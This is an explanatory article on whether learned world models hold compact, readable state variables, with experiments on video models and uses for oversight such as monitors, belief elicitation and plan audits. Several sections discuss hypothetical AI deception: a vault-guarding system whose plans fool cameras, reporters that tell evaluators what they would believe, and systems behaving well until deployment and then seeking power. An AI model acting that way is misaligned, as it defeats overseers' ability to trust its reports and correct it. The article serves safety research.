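# Compact state variables in learned world models and what they would mean for AI oversight

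## What is a compact state variable in a learned world model?

A world model is a machine-learning system, or part of one, that predicts how an environment will change, often in response to actions. It might predict the next few frames of a video of a ball rolling across a table, or use a robot's camera image and a planned arm movement to predict where a cup will end up. To make such predictions, the system needs an internal summary of the situation. This summary may contain state variables, which are quantities a person would recognise, such as the ball's position, its speed, or whether a door is locked. A state variable is compact when it takes up only a small part of the summary. Training does not guarantee that state variables will be compact. The same information can be mixed together across many numbers that support good predictions but do not match any short list of physical quantities.

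"World model" is a loose term. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers use it for predictive dynamics models, video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. Most of these use a neural network, which computes in layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit computes a number, its activation, from the numbers in earlier layers. The activations of one layer form a list, or vector. A vector of 1,024 numbers is a point in a space of 1,024 dimensions, where the same geometry applies as on a map.

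A latent state is a vector of this kind that summarises the model's situation. In Zhu's notation, an encoder φ turns the history of observations and actions so far, h, into a latent state z = φ(h), and a dynamics model predicts the next z from the current z and the chosen action. Zhu warns against confusing z with the true state of the environment, s. The environment's own laws govern s, while the model constructs z from what it has observed, and nothing guarantees a one-to-one match between them. If the ball rolls behind a box, the current frame no longer shows where it is, and the most that z can usefully hold is something like a probability distribution over positions. Researchers therefore have to test by experiment whether z encodes a particular state variable.

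### Three training goals

What a latent state contains depends partly on what the designers trained the model to predict.

One approach is to predict pixels. During training, a large fraction of the patches in a clip are hidden from VideoMAE v2, a video model, and the network is trained to reconstruct the missing pixels. Afterwards the designers keep only the encoder, which turns video into latent vectors. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, point out that this goal directly rewards preserving visual detail. Filling in gaps is not quite forecasting, so VideoMAE v2 is a world model only in a loose sense. Dreamer, a family of models for learning to act, also reconstructs observations, but it learns at the same time how its latent state changes.

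The joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts latent vectors instead of pixels. In V-JEPA 2, an encoder maps patches of video to these vectors, and a second network predicts the vectors of hidden or future patches. Because the model doesn't have to reproduce details such as the grain of a table, training favours features that are predictable over time. But as Zhu notes, an encoder that outputs the same constant for every input makes latent prediction perfect and useless, so designers have to prevent this collapse. Even without total collapse, the model may keep what is easy to predict and discard something that matters for control.

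Video diffusion models are trained to remove random noise that has been added to real clips. To generate a new clip, the model starts from noise and removes it over many steps. Because the computation runs across all those steps, there is no single obvious vector to examine. Joseph and colleagues set diffusion models aside for this reason, and results about encoders may not apply to these models.

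### Reading and changing a latent state

The standard tool for finding a variable in a latent state is the linear probe. Researchers freeze the model and run it on inputs for which they know the variable's true value, usually from a simulator. They record the activations **h** and fit a readout W**h** + b to predict that value, where W is a set of weights and b is a constant. They use a linear readout because it can only form weighted sums of the activations. A more powerful readout could compute the ball's speed from raw visual information, so its success would reveal little about the model.

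For a numerical variable, researchers usually score the probe by R², the share of the variable's variation that the probe accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the probe) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, a probe no better than guessing the average scores 0, and a bad probe can score below 0 on new data.

A probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and moving the latent state along that direction changes the probe's reading. Several directions together span a subspace, the set of all their weighted sums, much as "north" and "east" span the surface of a map. Researchers compare two subspaces by their principal angles. An angle of 0° means that the subspaces share a direction, and if all the angles are 90°, every direction in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other.

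Probing reads activations without changing them, so high probe accuracy alone cannot establish that a direction has a causal role in the model's predictions. In steering, researchers test for that role by changing the activations along chosen directions, letting the rest of the network run, and checking whether its predictions or behaviour change. If pushing the latent state towards "the ball is moving left" makes the model predict frames with the ball further left, those directions have a causal role in the prediction.

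### Physics engines and rules of thumb

The idea that a predictor might run on a few reusable variables comes largely from intuitive physics, the study of how people reason about everyday objects. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, proposed that people have an "intuitive physics engine" similar to the software that moves objects in a video game. On this view, a person judges whether a tower of blocks will fall by mentally simulating a rough copy of it several times. The runs differ because perception is noisy, and the person predicts that the tower will fall if it falls in most of them. The simulation uses the blocks' positions, masses and velocities, and the same variables could equally be used to predict which way the blocks will scatter.

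The rival view is that people use heuristics, rules that take little computation and work in a limited range of cases. The intuitive-physics entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives "If it's tall, it'll fall" as an example for the tower. This rule requires an estimate of height but no masses or velocities, and it can't predict the path of a thrown ball. Rules can also explain some well-known mistakes. Many people, including physics students, predict that a ball leaving a spiral tube will keep curving. A rule can also work when a simulation would lack the inputs. For example, people can predict that groceries will stay in the bag on the way home without knowing what the groceries are.

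Saying that a network simulates a process is a stronger claim than saying it computes the result step by step, because the steps of a simulation must match stages of the process. The encyclopedia entry describes a program that rotates an object by swapping rows and columns of a matrix of coordinates. The starting and final matrices describe the object correctly, but the ones in between do not match any stage of the rotation. A neural network could likewise produce the right final frame through intermediate activations that correspond to no moment in the world. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that a network contains a physics engine.

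Few researchers now defend either view in its pure form. Joseph and colleagues cite reviews that treat the distinction as a continuum, and some experiments support this. Smith, Battaglia and Tenenbaum (2023), in *Integrating heuristic and simulation-based reasoning in intuitive physics*, asked people to judge whether and how a balance beam would tip. Across five experiments, a mixture of simulation and rules could explain the answers, but neither could alone. People weighed the accuracy of a strategy against the mental effort it took. *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* (2025) describes people switching from simulation to a heuristic. Simulation matched their judgments in simpler scenes, but a linear heuristic matched them better when the simulation would have had to run past a certain length.

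Rule-based reasoning can also be broad. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* raises the possibility that a core set of rules about general physical behaviour could be nearly as flexible as a simulator. This matters for the debate about machines, because a machine could use rules without building a separate code for every task.

### One direction of motion, stored in two numbers or in eight

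A model can store one variable across several units, so "a few variables" does not necessarily mean a few units. For example, the direction in which a ball is moving is a single variable, an angle θ. The raw angle is awkward to store because 359° and 1° are nearly the same direction but very different numbers. A pair of units holding (cos θ, sin θ) avoids this jump, and as the ball's direction turns through a full circle, the pair of activations traces a circle.

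The same angle can also be stored in eight units whose preferred directions φ are spaced 45° apart. Each unit responds with cos(θ − φ), so its response is highest when the ball moves in its preferred direction and most negative when the ball moves the opposite way. Neuroscientists call such a response profile a tuning curve. For a ball moving at θ = 60°, the responses are as follows.

| Preferred direction φ | Response cos(60° − φ) | Weight cos φ | Response × weight |
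|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 45° | 0.966 | 0.707 | 0.683 |
| 90° | 0.866 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 135° | 0.259 | −0.707 | −0.183 |
| 180° | −0.500 | −1.000 | 0.500 |
| 225° | −0.966 | −0.707 | 0.683 |
| 270° | −0.866 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 315° | −0.259 | 0.707 | −0.183 |

The last column adds up to 2.000, and dividing by 4 gives 0.5, which is cos 60°. Using sin φ as the weights gives sin 60° in the same way. Both are weighted sums, so a linear probe can find them.

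The recovery works for every angle because of a familiar identity:

cos(θ − φ) = cos θ cos φ + sin θ sin φ

Only cos θ and sin θ change as the ball turns. Every possible response of the population is therefore a weighted sum of two fixed lists of numbers, the eight values of cos φ and the eight values of sin φ. This keeps the activations in a two-dimensional plane within the eight-dimensional space, where they trace a circle twice the size of the earlier one. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) makes the general point that different sets of tuned neurons can produce the same geometry. Here, comparing the units one by one would suggest two quite different codes, even though the distances between activation patterns are the same apart from overall scale.

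With sharper tuning, the activations span more dimensions. If each unit responds with cos(θ − φ) + cos 2(θ − φ), its response drops to half its peak about 39° from the preferred direction, compared with 60° for the plain cosine. The extra term adds cos 2θ and sin 2θ, so the activations span four dimensions. If the tuning is so sharp that each unit responds only to its own preferred direction, the eight patterns for those eight directions span all eight dimensions. Kriegeskorte and Wei describe the same effect for bell-shaped tuning curves, where narrower curves make the path of activations bend more strongly and span more dimensions.

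The weights in the table still recover cos θ exactly from the four-dimensional code, because with eight evenly spaced units the extra terms cancel out of the weighted sum. A researcher who looked only at probe accuracy therefore could not tell the two-dimensional code from the four-dimensional one.

All the eight-unit versions are distributed codes, meaning that they spread one quantity over many units. "Distributed" therefore means neither "unreadable" nor "high-dimensional".

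### Four properties that can come apart

Claims that a model "has" a variable such as direction usually run together several of the following.

- The variable is readable if a simple trained readout, such as a linear probe, can recover it from the latent state.
- It is compact if it occupies only a few dimensions of the latent state. There is no agreed cut-off. Two dimensions out of a thousand is compact by any standard, and for a few dozen the answer depends on what someone wants to do with them.
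- It is shared if many of the model's tasks draw on the same encoding. A task-specific code serves only one.
- It is used if it has a causal effect on the model's predictions or actions.

A variable can be readable from a network without being compact or affecting what the network does. Suppose a network has a hundred units, each sharply tuned to a particular direction, and later layers give their outputs zero weight. A probe can easily read direction from these units, but the code takes up many dimensions and doesn't affect any task.

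A code can be compact without being linearly readable or used by the model. For example, a model could store whether a door is locked in just two units, each with the value +1 or −1, where matching values mean the door is locked. If all four combinations are equally common, no weighted sum of the two units correlates with whether the door is locked, so the best linear probe scores an R² of 0. The model also doesn't use the information unless a later layer compares the two values.

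The same construction with twenty units gives a variable that the model uses but that is neither readable nor compact. The door is locked when an even number of units are at +1, and later layers compute this to predict whether a push will open it. A linear probe cannot detect whether the door is locked, though every prediction about the push depends on the code. If the model uses the code only for that prediction, the code is not shared either.

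If route planning also uses those twenty units, the variable becomes shared, though it is still far from compact and a linear probe still cannot read it. Sharing is the only property that cannot occur without another, since a code that several tasks use is by definition used in those tasks. But the code may still play no part in the particular prediction that someone is worried about. The usual evidence for sharing, that probes for two tasks pick out similar directions, is weaker than the definition requires. It shows that the information for both tasks can be found in a common place, but showing that both tasks depend on it requires an intervention such as steering.

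The physics-engine picture predicts that variables such as velocity have all four properties, but the predictions rest on separate assumptions, so evidence against one is not automatically evidence against the others. Joseph and colleagues, who tested the picture on video encoders, list "compact state variables" and "shared latent physics" as separate predictions. If direction filled dozens of dimensions, that would be evidence against compactness, but several tasks might still rely on those same dimensions.

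## Why would overseers want such variables?

An overseer often needs to know things that an AI system's outputs don't show. Suppose a warehouse robot is reaching for a box while a person kneels behind the shelf. If the robot's world model has a variable for the distance between its arm and the nearest person, the overseer could read that distance instead of guessing it from the camera image.

Overseers could use such variables in three ways. They could monitor a model by setting an alarm to sound when a variable crosses a threshold. They could find out what the model believes when its outputs may mislead them. Here, a "belief" is something that the latent state encodes and that the model's predictions depend on. They could also audit a proposed plan by running the world model forward under it and reading the states it predicts.

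### What each job needs

| Job | Readable | Compact | Shared | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Essential | Reduces the labelled data needed | Essential if one alarm is to cover many tasks | Essential if the alarm is about what the model will do |
| Eliciting beliefs | Essential, even where nobody can check the answer | Leaves fewer rival interpretations | Offers a cross-check | Essential |
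| Auditing plans | Essential at every predicted step | Helpful | Essential if a plan combines tasks | Essential |

To build a monitor for the robot, engineers record latent states in situations where they know the distance, then fit a readout that estimates the distance from those states. They choose an alarm threshold, say 30 cm, and check on fresh recordings how often the alarm misses a danger or sounds when there is none. A monitor can work without compact variables, but compactness reduces the number of labelled examples needed. A linear readout from 1,024 numbers has 1,024 weights and a constant, so with fewer than 1,025 labelled examples, many different readouts can fit the data equally well. If engineers already know which two dimensions hold the distance, they need to fit only two weights and a constant.

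Whether the robot must itself use the variable depends on the purpose of the alarm. If the overseer only wants to know where the person is, the world model serves as a sensor and an accurate reading is enough. To predict the robot's next move, the overseer needs a reading from the code that guides the arm. A robot could hold an accurate distance in one group of units and plan its movements from a faulty estimate in another. A monitor on the accurate group would then still show a safe distance while the planner was already steering the arm into a collision.

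Eliciting a belief starts in a similar way. Overseers collect questions whose answers they can check, fit a probe that answers them from the latent state, and then apply the probe to questions they can't check. For beliefs, it always matters whether the model uses the information. If the probe recovers a fact that no prediction or action depends on, the fact is present in the network, but it is a stretch to say the model believes it.

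To audit a plan, overseers start from the current latent state and have the dynamics model predict the state after each action. They apply their readouts to each predicted state and reject the plan if, for example, the arm comes too close to a person at step 14. This only works if readouts fitted to states from real images still work on predicted states. The dynamics model must also use the variable in its predictions. If those predictions don't depend on whether a door is locked, the readout may still show "locked" after an action that turns the key.

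Sharing variables across tasks matters most for audits because one plan may combine several tasks, such as opening a door, lifting a cup and driving past a person. If each task encodes the person's position in its own way, overseers need to know which encoding is active at each step.

### Ten readouts or two hundred

Overseers could save work if tasks shared one encoding of each variable. As a purely illustrative example, suppose a robot performs twenty tasks and overseers care about ten variables. With shared encodings, they need ten validated readouts. If every task has its own code for every variable, they need 20 × 10 = 200. At two days per readout, the work takes 20 days with shared encodings and 400 without, and overseers could have to repeat it if the robot is retrained.

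More readouts also produce more false alarms. Suppose each readout gives a false alarm in one hour out of a thousand, independently of the others. With ten readouts running at once, about 1% of hours contain at least one false alarm, and with two hundred, about 18% do.

Checking that the tasks really share the variables takes up part of the effort saved. Researchers would still have to run 200 steering tests to check that each of twenty tasks depends on each of ten variables. But those tests can reuse the ten encodings already found, so each should take less work than building a readout from scratch.

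### The diamond in the vault

The best-known version of the belief problem is a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in which an AI system guards a diamond in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators. A learned predictor takes the camera stream and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries them out. People rate predicted videos, another model learns to predict those ratings, and a search procedure picks the actions with the best predicted rating. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so the raters have to judge by the video.

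A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or makes the camera show an old picture, therefore gets the same rating as one that keeps the diamond safe. Yet the predictor must take the tampering into account somewhere in its computation, or it couldn't have predicted that the camera would still show a diamond after the real one was gone. Extra cameras help only until the search finds a plan that fools them all. Christiano and colleagues also dislike the idea of adding more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself.

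The designers would rather get answers from the predictor, so they attach a reporter, an extra output that draws on the predictor's internal computation, and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer. For example, they might let a weak AI operate the vault, so that any attempt at tampering is obvious.

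Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator looks up where the diamond is according to the predictor and puts the answer in human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe and gives that as the answer. The person's belief is correct in every training case, so the two reporters give identical answers. They differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, in which case the direct translator answers "No" and the human simulator answers "Yes". If the people who label the data mislabel some of it, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistakes.

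Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved theorems about this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it gives the most probable value under the agent's own world model, given what the agent observes. In their setup, an evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally is a simulator of the evaluator. If it makes none in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce the simulator, as long as the procedure doesn't favour one optimal agent over another. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is. It also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the agent, which Friedl and colleagues suggest using to provide feedback.

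Some researchers still hope that training on outputs will generalise well. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under varying levels of oversight, telling it how good the oversight is each time, and then asking at deployment for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. This might work, but it depends on how the model extrapolates to oversight better than any used in training.

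### What a "diamond present" variable would add

Christiano and colleagues test ideas in a game where one side proposes a training method and the other looks for a case that defeats it. One proposal is to let a person operate the vault and label the results. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, but an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90, so a reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong in training. A reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred, gets it right, but it still fails on an attack based on physics that no person understands.

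Another proposal is to penalise complicated reporters, because a human simulator has to model how people interpret what they see, while a direct translator only has to find the predictor's internal representation of the diamond. The proposal fails if the predictor is so large, and its concepts so different from human ones, that translating it is more complicated than simulating a person.

A compact variable would avoid that counterexample. If a single direction in the latent state encoded whether the real diamond was on the pedestal, the direct translator would need only one set of weights and a threshold. It would almost certainly be simpler than any human simulator, so a penalty on complexity would favour it.

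The training labels would still be ambiguous even if the variables were compact. A predictor that also models people might have one variable for "the diamond is there" and another for "a person would think the diamond is there", and the two would agree in every case that people can label. Overseers could try to tell them apart by steering. Changing the first variable should alter what the model predicts when someone opens the case and picks up the stone, while changing the second should alter what it predicts the guards will say. This experiment is manageable with two directions, but overseers would have many more candidates to test if both facts were spread over hundreds of dimensions.

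It also matters whether the model uses the variable. Christiano and colleagues list informal signs that a model "knows" a fact. One is that some feature of its computation reliably correlates with the fact, and that this correlation helps the model do well at its training task. They offer these signs as evidence, not as a definition, and none of the signs requires the feature to be compact.

Christiano and colleagues were presenting the Alignment Research Center's approach to eliciting latent knowledge. The center offered prizes for methods of doing this, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. The problem is still open. Friedl and colleagues state it formally but do not solve it.

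### When no variable corresponds to "diamond"

Overseers can read the diamond's location from the predictor only if the predictor has something that corresponds to a diamond. In an ontology mismatch, it doesn't, because the predictor represents the world in variables that don't match human concepts.

Some mismatches are easy to resolve. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor with an entry for each point in space that records what is there. Suppose the vault contains 1,000 such points, each with a unit that is 1 if the diamond is at that point and 0 otherwise. The sum of these units is 1 if the diamond is in the vault and 0 if it isn't. A linear probe can find this sum, even though the diamond's position is encoded across 1,000 dimensions.

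A predictor that tracked individual atoms would be harder to translate, because the translator would have to work out which arrangements of atoms count as the diamond. Christiano and colleagues thought such a deep difference in physics was unlikely. They worried more about messy mismatches, where parts of the computation don't correspond to any concept a person would recognise. They were unsure whether these mismatches made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

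Compactness doesn't guarantee a match either. Another of their examples is an AI that makes long-term social predictions from principles that never mention any individual's beliefs or preferences. Those principles might rest on a few variables that are shared across tasks and used in every prediction. An overseer who wanted to know what a particular person believed would still have to work out whether and how those variables relate to that person.

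Sometimes the model has no belief to translate. If a real diamond and a glass replica make no difference to anything the model has to predict, training does not push the model to distinguish them, and a better readout would not help. Friedl and colleagues avoid such cases by assuming that the agent and its developers share the same set of variables. They acknowledge that without this assumption, it isn't clear what an honest answer would be.

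### Ontology translation as a matrix

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) treats translation between ontologies mathematically. It starts from the problem that evaluators can misjudge what an AI system has done. In one early experiment, people watched a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but this looked like a grasp, so they gave positive feedback. If the designers had known what the evaluators believed, they could have credited the feedback to grasping the ball instead of to what the hand actually did.

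Let ξ be a full record of the system's behaviour. The evaluator's ontology λ turns this record into a list of feature strengths λ(ξ), and a second list R holds the value the evaluator places on each feature. The true value of the behaviour is

G(ξ) = λ(ξ) · R

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The evaluator sees only an observation o and forms a belief ε(o) about the features, which may be wrong. The feedback is therefore ε(o) · R.

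In one of their examples, a reviewer judges blocks of code by four features: vulnerability, syntax error, simplicity and validity. One block has true features (1, 0, 0, 1), but the reviewer misses the vulnerability and believes they are (0, 0, 0, 1). If the reviewer never spots a vulnerability in any block, the first entry of every ε(o) is 0. The feedback would then be the same whatever value R gave to vulnerabilities, so a system that learned from it could reward them.

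The ambiguity disappears if the reviewer also sees a block whose vulnerability is obvious, so that the reviewer's belief is (1, 0, 0, 1). Suppose this block scores −3 and the block that only looks clean scores 1. A vulnerability is then worth −4, so anyone who knows about the hidden one can correct the clean-looking block's score to 1 − 4 = −3. The reviewer's mistake does no harm because the designers know what the reviewer believed.

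In practice designers know neither the true features nor the beliefs, and Lang and Forré propose getting both from a large neural network. Let λ̂(ξ) be the network's activations when it processes the full record. A linear ontology translation is a fixed matrix Ψ such that

Ψ λ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ) for every ξ

They also need a version of the network whose activations ε̂(o) reproduce the evaluator's beliefs, mistakes included, so that Ψ ε̂(o) = ε(o) for every o. If both conditions hold, the list R̂ = ΨᵀR, where Ψᵀ is Ψ with its rows and columns swapped, does the same work in the network's terms:

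R̂ · λ̂(ξ) = R · Ψλ̂(ξ) = R · λ(ξ) = G(ξ)

The same R̂ also reproduces the feedback from ε̂(o). Designers can therefore train a linear readout to predict the feedback from ε̂(o), then apply that readout to λ̂(ξ) to estimate the true value. Ψ must exist for this to work, but designers don't need to write it down. If every λ̂(ξ) is a weighted sum of the activations ε̂(o), any readout that fits the feedback exactly will also give the true value.

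Each row of Ψ is a linear probe that makes no errors. The condition therefore requires every relevant human feature to be readable by such a probe, but it doesn't require the code to be compact. The eight-unit cosine code for direction meets this condition, but the two-unit code for a locked door does not.

In the vault example, λ̂ supplies the information that a direct translator would report, and ε̂ is a human simulator that the designers build on purpose. Lang and Forré consider ε̂ the most speculative part of the proposal. They suggest obtaining it by prompting the network to think like a typical human evaluator, or by using an earlier, less capable version of the network. Such a prompt might change the outputs without changing the internal activations. Lang and Forré also assume that a sufficiently capable network has an exact Ψ, based on evidence that networks represent many human concepts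 linearly. Severe ontology mismatch would make that assumption false.

### Would access to the world model be enough?

Ruthenis goes much further in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, arguing that if overseers could read and edit everything in an advanced AI's world model, that would be enough to align it, even if its plans and values stayed opaque. Aligning the AI here means making it pursue what its designers intend.

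The argument begins with the difficulty of specifying a goal. People care about whether the diamond is safe, but designers can usually only measure things like camera images. With a readable world model, designers could define the goal in terms of the diamond variable. They could then fine-tune the existing system towards that goal, or keep only the world model and either train a new decision-maker on top of it or write a search procedure by hand.

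This works only if the world model contains concepts that people recognise. Ruthenis relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that efficient ways of summarising the world depend mostly on the world and not on who is summarising it. Different learners should then arrive at similar concepts. For example, a capable predictor would end up with something like "tree" because trees share many features worth remembering.

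Ruthenis also expects the concepts to be stored in a consistent format. The facts a planner will need can't be predicted, so it must be able to access every concept in the world model. That would be difficult if each concept had its own format. Researchers who worked out the common format could read the whole world model without decoding it feature by feature.

The last premise is that the AI has a single world model rather than a collection of fragments. Ruthenis gives the example of an AI that plays chess and argues with people. If the two activities never overlap, separate models will do. But if the AI argues with its opponent during a game, the argument may distract the opponent, and the opponent's moves may reveal how they think. An AI with a single model of both activities can use these connections.

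Together, the premises predict variables that are readable, shared and used, but not necessarily geometrically compact. A consistent format could still take up hundreds of dimensions per concept.

Ruthenis acknowledges evidence against the premise of a single world model. Researchers used an editing method called ROME to make a language model treat the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome. The model then answered questions about the tower as if it were there, but didn't mention the tower when the topic was Rome. Ruthenis suspects that researchers have failed to find the unified model, or that unified models only appear in more capable systems. Either could be true, but in both cases the systems that researchers can study don't support the premise.

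One commenter objected that a world model may contain several variables that roughly match the same human concept, and that training affects which ones it learns. Overseers would then need some control over how the model learns, as well as access to the trained model. Ruthenis similarly notes, in discussing abstractions, that an AI could group people by country or by profession, and that neither grouping can be recovered from the other.

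Another reader was optimistic about finding variables for objects such as chairs but pessimistic about finding one for "human values". A third objection was that even a strong form of the hypothesis covers only concepts that have a natural abstraction, that the AI has learned faithfully, and that people can understand. Someone replied in the thread, accepting that the argument depends on the hypothesis being right.

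These objections weaken the claim about alignment more than the case for everyday oversight. An alarm for "person near the arm" needs a variable for people and a variable for distance, and both are plausibly natural abstractions. To align a powerful system as Ruthenis proposes, designers would also need a variable for what they want the system to pursue.

### Beliefs and aims

Two of Ruthenis's routes discard the original decision-maker, so its aims no longer matter. Overseers who keep it have to deal with its aims. Friedl and colleagues prove that if two goals favour the same behaviour in every training situation but diverge elsewhere, training may produce a system that competently pursues the wrong one. Christiano and colleagues concede that under their own plan, even if a reporter made it possible to define a good reward, training on that reward might produce a system that behaves well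 until deployment and then seeks power. They expect techniques for eliciting knowledge to help with this problem too, but they don't claim that an honest reporter would solve it.

Suppose two SmartVaults have identical world models, but one chooses actions that keep the diamond on its pedestal and the other chooses actions that keep the diamond in the camera picture. They behave the same way as long as neither can tamper with the camera. If both then consider a plan that would let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows an old picture, a perfect readout of either system would show that the diamond will be gone. Overseers could block the plan in either case, but they could not tell from the readout which system they had.

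## Do video models store physics in a few shared variables?

Joseph and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether video models store physics in a few shared variables by looking inside trained copies of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. They concluded that these models use codes that spread over many dimensions and differ from task to task. Their measurements show that the obvious ways of steering a motion variable fail, but several of the measurements would be much the same in a network that did have compact, shared variables.

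### A jump a third of the way through

Both models are transformers. They cut the video into patches, give each patch a vector, and update the vectors layer by layer. In every layer, components called attention heads move information between patches. At each layer, Joseph and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the patches in a clip and trained a separate linear probe on the average.

Their first probes classified videos as possible or impossible. The videos came from IntPhys, a benchmark of computer-generated scenes in matched pairs. In the impossible version, an object might vanish, turn from a cube into a cone, or suddenly reverse its path. The two versions differ only at a single break point, so colour and texture don't reveal which is which.

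In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, probe accuracy stays near 50% in the early layers, which is no better than guessing. It then climbs to about 85–95% roughly a third of the way through the network, in what Joseph and colleagues call the Physics Emergence Zone. The largest VideoMAE-v2 shows a similar jump, but the smaller versions do not reliably show one. Accuracy peaks in the middle third and declines towards the output, so an overseer who probed only the last layer would get less accurate results.

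To find out which quantities become readable in this zone, the researchers rendered 392 short videos of a ball moving without friction in one of eight directions and at one of seven speeds. Probes can read speed from the earliest layers but can read direction reliably only from the zone onwards. Before that, the traces of direction depend on the ball's position in the frame. Between layers 7 and 8 of V-JEPA 2 Large, single patches begin to carry enough information to read direction, and a probe trained on one half of the frame starts to work on the other half. Direction becomes readable at the same depth in scenes with several moving objects, though the probes score much lower there.

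The jump doesn't happen for every task. Probes that detect shuffled frames improve at about the same depth, but probes that count objects or classify still images do not. The zone therefore seems to be related to how a scene changes over time.

Joseph and colleagues also argue that the model doesn't derive acceleration from velocity in stages, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. They found that acceleration is readable as early as velocity. However, every accelerating ball in their videos starts at rest and is under a constant force, so its average velocity over the clip is proportional to its acceleration. A probe could therefore predict acceleration correctly every time from average velocity alone.

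### Motion and plausibility at right angles

Direction and plausibility become readable at the same depth, so the network might be using direction to work out plausibility. Joseph and colleagues tested this by comparing the subspaces that the two sets of probes read from. They measured the principal angles between the subspaces and the fraction of the plausibility subspace that lies inside the motion subspace.

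The average angles were 69–83°, and the overlap was 7–13% for direction and about 3% or less for speed. The overlaps measured in V-JEPA 2 Large are almost exactly what would be expected between random subspaces. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, a random subspace of k dimensions captures on average k/1,024 of any other subspace.

| Layer | Motion variable | Dimensions of its subspace | Average angle to plausibility | Overlap | Overlap expected by chance |
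|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Direction | 136 | 69.1° | 12.9% | 13.3% |
| 8 | Speed | 28 | 80.7° | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| 23 | Direction | 400 | 51.5° | 38.9% | 39.1% |

The angles also follow from the number of dimensions. A random line makes an angle of about arccos √(k/1,024) with a subspace of k dimensions, which gives 68.6°, 80.5° and 51.3° for the three rows. The direction subspace is "closer" to plausibility than the speed subspace only because it has more dimensions.

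Chance-level overlap is evidence against the simplest kind of reuse, in which the plausibility probe reads the same numbers as the direction probe. Joseph and colleagues conclude that it rules out reuse, but a network can use a variable and write the result somewhere else. Suppose a network stores a ball's direction before and after a certain moment in four units, compares the two directions, and records in a fifth unit whether the ball reversed. The direction probes would read the first four units and the plausibility probe would read the fifth, so the two subspaces would be perpendicular. Yet erasing the four direction units before the comparison would also destroy the plausibility signal.

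The design of IntPhys also makes the two sets of probes more likely to be perpendicular. The videos come in matched pairs, and an object sets off in the same direction in the possible and the impossible version. That direction hardly helps a probe tell the two versions apart, so any weight on it would mostly add noise. Even a real physics engine could produce perpendicular probes on these videos.

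Joseph and colleagues intervened on the attention heads that feed both the direction and plausibility signals. A more direct test would erase direction in the emergence zone, let the later layers run, and check whether plausibility becomes harder to decode.

### What happens without nearby attention

In the emergence zone, some attention heads draw mostly on patches nearby in space and time. Joseph and colleagues blocked this local attention, rescaled the rest, and measured how well probes could read direction and plausibility and classify still images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Each time step in the table covers two frames.

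| Attention blocked | Direction (R²) | Plausibility (accuracy) | Still images (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 7 patches in space | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Within 3 steps in time | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Within 3 patches and 1 step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Both physical readings depend on local attention, while image classification hardly does. Heavier blocking of attention does broader damage, and image classification accuracy falls to 11.2% at the most extreme setting.

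The table is better evidence about sharing than the angles are. In the last row, direction is almost unreadable, yet plausibility accuracy is about the same as in the second row, where direction is nearly intact. An accuracy of about 62% therefore does not seem to require a linearly readable direction. In the third row, direction is still fairly easy to read, but plausibility accuracy is close to chance. These results support the view that the two signals are at least partly separate, but they don't show whether the other 16 percentage points of plausibility accuracy depend on direction.

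### Counting dimensions by removing probes

To measure how compact each variable is, Joseph and colleagues trained a probe on the activations, removed the axis or axes it read, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until the probes performed near chance. This took about 20 probes for plausibility and 40–50 for direction, or as many as 80 for direction near the output. Each direction probe has two outputs, for the sine and cosine of the angle, so it removes two dimensions.

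These counts vary a good deal within the same preprint. Its appendix reports 7–15 dimensions for the plausibility subspace through most of the middle layers, which it describes as compact, but 136 dimensions for direction at layer 8, which would be 68 probes. In a steering experiment at the same layer, with fewer training videos, the sequence ended after 25 probes. The stopping rule also varies, with one count of direction ending when R² falls below 0.3 and another when it falls below 0.1.

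A more basic difficulty is that the procedure can find several dimensions where the variable occupies only one. Suppose two units both record a ball's speed, with some noise:

h₁ = speed + e₁ and h₂ = speed + e₂

Suppose speed has variance 100, and the noise terms e₁ and e₂ are independent with variances 1 and 4. When speed rises by 10, both units rise by 10 on average, so speed moves the activations along the axis (1, 1).

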